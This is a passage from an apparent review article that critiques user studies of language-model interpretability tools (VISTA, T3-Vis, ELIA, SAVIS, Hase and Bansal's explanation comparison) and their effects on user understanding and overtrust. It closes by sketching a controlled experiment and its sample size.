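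This method doesn't require the model's weights, but the provider must show the full reasoning and let users restart it partway through. It also takes a lot of computation. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 continuations per sentence, each about half the length of the solution on average, analyzing one solution requires generating roughly 30 million tokens.

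VISTA, which Ahmed and colleagues present as attention visualization, avoids this cost by not using the language model at all. Its scores come from GloVe, an older set of word vectors in which each word always has the same 50 numbers. The tool adds up the vectors of all the words in a prompt. It then subtracts one word at a time and measures the effect in three ways:

- **Direction** is $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the full sum and the sum without the word.
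- **Length** is the relative change in the length of the sum.
- **Dimensions** adds up the absolute values of the word's 50 numbers, with extra weight where their sign is opposite to that of the full sum.

The product of the three is the word's importance. These are some of the scores that the paper gives for "The AI system processes natural language effectively":

| Word | Direction | Length | Dimensions | Importance |
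|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.89 | 0.76 | 15.67 | 10.60 |
| natural | 0.45 | 0.38 | 6.20 | 1.06 |
| The | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.0018 |

VISTA scores would be the same for every language model and every answer. They also ignore word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get identical heatmaps. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that GloVe misses meanings that depend on context and that the method doesn't model interactions between words. Showing VISTA scores beside real attention weights could be an interesting comparison with plain word meaning, but it can't confirm what the model did.

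Multiplying the three measures can also give an important word too low a score. Ahmed and colleagues include the third measure partly so that "not" gets enough weight even when its direction and length scores are low. But if those two scores are both 0.05, even a third score of 10 gives a product of only 0.025. The colour bands don't fit the range of the product either. The paper describes scores above 0.5 as high, but every word in its example except "The" exceeds 0.5, including "natural", which the paper calls moderately important.

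The example scores can't have come from the formulas. The prompt has seven words, and each of the seven shortened sums leaves out a different one, so the shortened sums add up to six times the full sum. Their components along the full sum, as fractions of its length, must therefore total 6, but the printed direction and length scores allow a total of at most about 0.3. Even if the numbers are only illustrative, they make removing a single word look far more disruptive than it can be.

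Ahmed and colleagues also propose a statistical model that predicts a word's importance rank from the three measures and the word's position. They train it on rankings from the original product, so it learns to approximate VISTA's scores and still contains no information about the language model.

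## Whether combined views help users

A display can fit on the screen and show accurate scores without helping anyone who reads it. Researchers who test interpretability tools on people have looked for four kinds of benefit:

- Liking: people say that they enjoy the tool or find its explanations helpful.
- Usability: people can operate the tool without much effort or confusion.
- Prediction: people can tell what the model will output for a text before they see the answer.
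- Correction: people find the model's errors and reduce them, for example by rewriting the prompt.

A tool can provide some of these benefits without the others. Someone might enjoy exploring a model's attention maps and still be unable to predict how it will label the next film review. Prediction and correction are better evidence that a person understands the model, but they are harder to measure. A questionnaire is enough to measure liking and usability, whereas a prediction test needs texts for which the researcher knows the model's output and the participant doesn't. This may be why most studies of combined views have measured only liking and usability.

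### Liking and usability

Li and colleagues demonstrated T3-Vis, which shows attention, token attribution and head scores, to 20 researchers who regularly work with transformers. The researchers liked how the tool displays attention on long documents, and some thought the attribution maps gave useful clues about the model's decisions. Others worried about losing information when the tool reduces internal vectors to two dimensions. Because the researchers watched the tool instead of using it, their comments are not evidence of its usability.

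*ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that combines attention maps with a logit lens for a model that classifies images. Six students, five of whom had already studied or worked with deep learning, explored it for about 20 minutes. They gave it an average usability score of 90.42 out of 100 and rated the workload at 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 7. Three students said that watching the class scores settle from layer to layer helped them understand how the prediction develops. The team didn't test this understanding, for instance by asking the students to predict the model's label for a new image.

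Attention highlights got much lower ratings in a medical setting. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research articles by type of study. The interface showed the model's predicted type and its probability. In some abstracts, it also marked the words by attention weight, averaged over the heads of the last layer, using background colour, text brightness or bars under the words. Other abstracts were unmarked.

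The experts rated the predicted probability above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. Carvallo and colleagues list average ratings from 1.57 to 2.58 for the highlighted words, and bars got the lowest ratings for every type of article. The experts also reported the most frustration with bars (49.4 out of 100) and the least with no highlights (27.8). Only five experts took part, so one who strongly disliked bars could have had a large effect on these ratings.

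The model was also so accurate (an average F1 score of 0.97 out of 1) that an expert who accepted its labels would nearly always have been right. Highlights would have been most useful when the model was wrong, but Carvallo and colleagues didn't report the experts' accuracy with each display, so the study can't show whether highlights helped them catch those errors.

### What people learn from a tool

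Some researchers have tested what people know after using a tool, which is different from all four outcomes. Cho et al. (2026) presented a version of Transformer Explainer that guides beginners through GPT-2, from tokens and attention maps to next-word probabilities. They randomly assigned people with little knowledge of generative AI to spend up to 45 minutes using the tool, reading a blog post or watching a video. Everyone then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz without access to the material.

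The tool's users answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for both comparisons). On the questions about attention, their advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.056). Cho and colleagues analyzed results from 90 people after excluding 38 who failed attention checks or spent too little time on the material. Each group was checked on its own material, so the checks may have removed different kinds of people from different groups.

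The quiz included questions such as why a transformer uses several attention heads. Someone can answer this without being able to predict what GPT-2 will write next. The tool also differed from the blog post and the video in many ways, including animation, guided text and the option to enter a prompt, so the study can't isolate the effect of the attention maps.

People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but their quiz scores were as low as the blog readers'. Studies that rely on questionnaires may therefore overestimate how well people understand.

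### ELIA's near-perfect scores

ELIA, which Aaron Eidt and Nils Feldhus present in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, has an attribution page, a function vector page and a circuit page, but shows no attention maps. The function vector page compares the OLMo-2 model's internal vector for a prompt with average vectors for different kinds of instruction, such as translating a word or naming a capital. The circuit page traces how features in early layers influence features in later ones. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes the explanations on all three pages.

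Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA in a session of about an hour with 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. The students gave the attribution heatmap a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study, even though it came with a written explanation. They gave a three-dimensional plot of the function vectors a median of 5 for clarity.

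Eidt and Feldhus report a significant difference between the ratings of the three pages (p = 0.006). However, they used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which assumes that separate groups of people provided the ratings, but the same students rated all three pages.

The students also answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Those with expert experience averaged 1.00, those with intermediate experience 0.98 and novices 0.95. Experience did not correlate significantly with score (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus concluded that ELIA had reduced barriers to comprehension for less experienced people.

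The scores are weak evidence for this conclusion. Novices averaged 0.95 on a nine-question test, missing less than half a question each, which left almost no room for experts to do better. If the questions were easy, students might have scored just as well without ELIA's explanations. The study had no control group that saw the same charts without any text, so it can't rule this out. The students also often relied on the facilitator for context, which may have raised their scores.

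With 18 people, an observed correlation of 0.30 could come from a true value anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.7, and a value near 0.7 would mean a strong advantage for experienced users. The lack of a significant correlation therefore isn't evidence that novices and experts understood the charts equally well.

The study also didn't test whether combining the measures helped. Eidt and Feldhus show how a user could use all three pages on "The capital of France is", but the students rated and answered questions about each page separately.

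### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested directly whether several explanations help people predict a model better than one does. They used small classifiers for film reviews and for records of people's income. Participants received one of four explanations or a Composite of all four:

- LIME scores each word or other input by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs.
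- Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, such as the presence of one word.
- Prototype shows a similar training example.
- Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the prediction flips.

None of these shows attention weights, but the Composite has the same purpose as a combined view, since each explanation could supply information the others lack.

In one task, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In another task, they saw a text with the model's prediction and had to predict its output for an edited version. For example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative.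 Even with explanations of the original prediction, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs so that participants couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed once participants had explanations, and how they rated those explanations from 1 to 7:

| Explanation | Change, reviews | Change, income | Rating, reviews | Rating, income |
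|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain on income records was statistically significant. The Composite got some of the highest ratings but had no clear effect on accuracy (p = 0.486 for reviews and p = 0.952 for income). On income records, it did much worse than LIME alone, even though it included LIME. The other explanations may have distracted people from LIME's. But the margins of error are about 9 points for LIME and 10 for the Composite, so the gap could also be due to chance.

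The ratings didn't predict who would answer correctly either. For reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that raising a rating from 4 to 5 would change accuracy by between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A high rating for a tool like ViT-Explainer therefore can't replace a prediction test.

Every participant in the study received explanations in the second round and saw the same examples and test items twice, so some of the gains could have come from practice. A group that repeated the task without explanations would have shown how much.

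### Correcting errors with SAVIS

In their test of SAVIS, the tool that shows attention between sentences, Seo and colleagues measured how well people corrected a language model's errors. Twenty participants tried to improve the model's ratings of 100 public comments on US environmental policy and 230 Amazon reviews. The model rated each text as 0 or 1 on trust, satisfaction, commitment and control mutuality, a concept from public relations research about who has influence in a relationship. Participants spent 60 minutes on each dataset, looking for errors and revising the prompt.

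Before any revisions, the model's average accuracy was 77.5% on the comments and 82.5% on the reviews. The table gives the result for comments first and the result for reviews second:

| Display | Errors found | Minutes to identify an error | Prompt revisions | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visualization | 1.5 / 1.8 | 46.3 / 42.9 | 4.4 / 5.3 | 83.13 / 83.10 |
| BertViz | 5.3 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 3.5 / 4.3 | 86.25 / 83.70 |
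| Dodrio | 6.9 / 7.4 | 8.8 / 8.3 | 2.5 / 3.4 | 87.75 / 84.46 |
| SAVIS | 7.2 / 7.8 | 7.9 / 7.4 | 2.3 / 3.4 | 88.50 / 84.95 |
| SAVIS with BertViz | 8.8 / 9.0 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 2.4 / 3.3 | 91.75 / 87.72 |

Participants found the most errors and reached the highest accuracy when they used SAVIS with BertViz. Both tools show attention, SAVIS between sentences and BertViz between tokens. The result therefore suggests that seeing attention at two scales helps, but it doesn't show whether adding a different kind of measure would help.

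Dodrio comes closer to such a test because it shows attention together with token attribution and grammar. Final accuracy with Dodrio was 1.5 points higher than with BertViz on the comments and 0.8 points higher on the reviews, a difference of about two texts in each dataset. This small gain may not come from token attribution, because Dodrio also has a different layout and runs as a web page, while participants used the other tools in a programming notebook. Dodrio's developers demonstrated it mainly on a version of BERT, and Seo and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to the model in this comparison.

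#### Who used which tool

Seo and colleagues don't report how they assigned participants to the five conditions, how much results varied between people or whether any differences were statistically significant. If each person's error count was a whole number, the average of 6.1 errors rules out the simplest design, five equal groups of four people, because four whole numbers can't have an average between 6 and 6.25.

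At least some participants therefore probably used more than one tool. If all 20 had used every tool on both datasets, each would have worked for ten hours. By their second hour with a dataset, they would have known many of its errors, which would favour the tools they used later. Varying the order would reduce this problem, but Seo and colleagues don't mention an order.

The accuracy figures are also puzzling. Seo and colleagues describe them as averages from 20 participants, but all 40 figures, one for each combination of display, dataset and rated quality, correspond to a whole or half number of texts. For example, 85.87% of 230 reviews is 197.5 reviews. An average over 20 people would be a whole or half number only about one time in ten. The figures may be medians, or each may be the average of just two results.

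Seo and colleagues do not define the time measure. If participants with SAVIS and BertViz took 8.3 minutes for each of 8.8 errors, they would have needed 73 minutes, which is longer than the 60-minute session. The numbers could still be right if the study divided 60 minutes by each person's number of errors and averaged the results. For example, someone who found 5 errors would have a time of 12 minutes and someone who found 13 would have 4.6 minutes, giving averages of 9 errors and 8.3 minutes. In that case, participants differed greatly, and the time column adds little information beyond the error count.

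#### Whether the improved prompts would work on new texts

Seo and colleagues mention no separate test set, so participants apparently revised their prompts on the same texts used to measure final accuracy. A participant could have added an instruction that fixed four comments and gained four points without making the prompt better in general. The group without a visualization could do this too and revised its prompts more often, so comparing the groups removes some of the problem. But participants who found more errors had more chances to tailor their prompts to those errors.

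In two case studies, public relations practitioners used SAVIS to raise average accuracy to 94% on the comments and 89.89% on the reviews. One comment opened with a sentence strongly supporting an environmental law, but the model rated trust as 0. SAVIS showed a score of only 0.06 between that sentence and the final rating. The practitioners then changed the prompt to make the model reason in steps, a common remedy they could have tried without looking at attention.

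People using SAVIS on the reviews noticed that the model misread phrases such as "I would have given 5 stars if". A careful reader might spot this pattern from the wrong ratings alone. SAVIS may have helped partly by making people read the errors closely, which other displays could also do regardless of what they show.

### Misreading and overtrust

A display can also make people confident in a wrong conclusion. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues reported in 2020 that data scientists often trusted interpretability tools too much, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

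People can misread even a single measure. For *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Hendrik Schuff and colleagues gave random scores to the words in 150 sentences and showed the scores as colours. Fifty crowdworkers then gave 7,500 ratings of how important particular words had been to the model. Although the colours showed the answer, the ratings also depended on the word's sentiment and on how far through the experiment the worker was. A combined view gives people more colours and scores to misread, though this experiment didn't test one.

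Schuff and colleagues also found that bar charts removed the influence of word length on people's ratings, but the medical experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study found bars the least helpful display. A designer who relies only on user preferences might therefore reject the display that people read more accurately.

#### Checking AI-written explanations

ELIA checks the written explanations for mistakes by having Qwen list the factual claims in each one. A program compares numerical claims with the data behind the chart, and Qwen judges whether vaguer claims are plausible. Eidt and Feldhus recognize that the model may approve its own errors, and they use fixed rules to reduce that risk.

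On the attribution page, 181 of 204 claims passed these checks, so about one in nine failed. On the other pages, between 91.7% and 100% of claims passed, depending on the chart.

ELIA marks some claims as verified on weak evidence. In one example, the explanation included the claim that the token "of" connected "capital" to "France" and ensured that the model produced "Paris". ELIA marked this as verified because the average attribution score of "of" was 0.15, above the threshold of 0.08. The score supports the claim that "of" had some influence, but not that it had this specific role. A user who sees the whole sentence marked as verified will probably believe both.

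#### Accepting wrong answers

AI-written explanations may also persuade people to accept wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

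| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7 | 46.9 |

An argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. When people saw arguments on both sides, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. But each condition includes only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of 4 or 7 points could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues also conclude that full reasoning increases acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the table shows that people accepted wrong answers about as often with the reasoning as without it.

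The study also found that people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the full reasoning helpful. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

These explanations concerned exam answers instead of charts of a model's internals, so the effects may differ in size for a tool like ELIA. ELIA's explanation of "Paris" was also one-sided, since it gave the user no reason to doubt the attribution scores. A version with arguments on both sides could, for example, mention that another attribution method ranked the tokens differently.

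The wider evidence is mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. It also cites an experiment in which marking uncertain tokens reduced overreliance but didn't reliably help people decide when to trust the model.

In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions that required judgements about trust, with and without AI-written explanations. The explanations increased accuracy by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%. But if the explanations were mostly right, the volunteers could have improved on both measures just by following them. Separate results for cases where the AI was wrong would show whether the explanations also misled people.

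### An experiment to isolate the added measure

None of these studies compared an attention display with an otherwise identical one that also showed another kind of measure. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning people to five groups with the same interface, texts and time limit. The percentages below are invented to show how to interpret the results:

| Display | Correct predictions of the model's output |
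|---|---|
| Text and model outputs only | 60% |
| Attention | 62% |
| Token attribution | 68% |
| Attention and token attribution | 69% |
| Attention and shuffled attribution scores | 63% |

Adding attention to token attribution raises the result by only 1 point, from 68% to 69%. A researcher who compared the combined view only with attention would report a gain of 7 points. The combined view would be worth the extra space if it did clearly better than both of its parts, for instance by reaching 75%. The group with shuffled scores shows how much people gain from just having a second display, which might make them read the text more carefully. The researchers would tell these participants afterwards that the scores were fake.

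#### Prediction and correction tasks

All participants would first study examples of the model's outputs and predict its output for new texts. They would then study the examples again with their assigned display and predict the outputs for another set of texts of similar difficulty. The group without a display would also repeat the task, to show the effect of practice, which Hase and Bansal couldn't separate out. The model should be wrong on half the test texts, so that people can't do well by giving the correct answer each time.

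Studies of combined views should score users' predictions of the model's answer separately from their knowledge of the correct answer. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) does this in a test with bird images, where a participant can identify the bird correctly but fail to predict the model's mistake. Participants also rated their confidence, which averaged 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones with the paper's own method. Collecting such ratings for a combined view would show whether it makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

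In the correction task, participants would revise a prompt using one set of texts, and the researchers would measure the revised prompt's accuracy on texts that no participant had seen.

Using a model with a known flaw would also help. The researchers could train a classifier to call any film review negative if it contains the word "runtime", then ask participants which word caused a prediction and check their answers. Some trials should include attribution scores that wrongly point to another word. If people with the combined view noticed that attention conflicted with those scores, they would reject the scores more often than people who saw attribution alone. If they accepted the scores just as often, adding attention would not protect them from overtrust.

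A sixth group could see edited texts instead of a second score. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that removes or replaces parts of a text and calculates attribution scores from the results. The tool shows the scores in a table with examples, so users can see the evidence behind them.

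#### How many people it would need

Suppose people predict 65% of outputs correctly with one measure, and researchers want to detect a gain of 5 percentage points from adding another. If each person makes 32 predictions and underlying skill has a standard deviation of 8 points, each group would need about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level. The five main groups would need about 425 people in total, compared with 125 in Palod and colleagues' study and 20 in the SAVIS comparison. Adjusting for each person's first-round score would reduce the number needed.

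Researchers can recruit that many beginners online, but specialists who read attention maps fluently are much harder to find. A study of beginners might miss benefits that require expertise, such as those in the HeadVis case studies, where the tool's developers did the analysis. A study of specialists would need fewer people if each person used several displays in random order, with different texts for each display.
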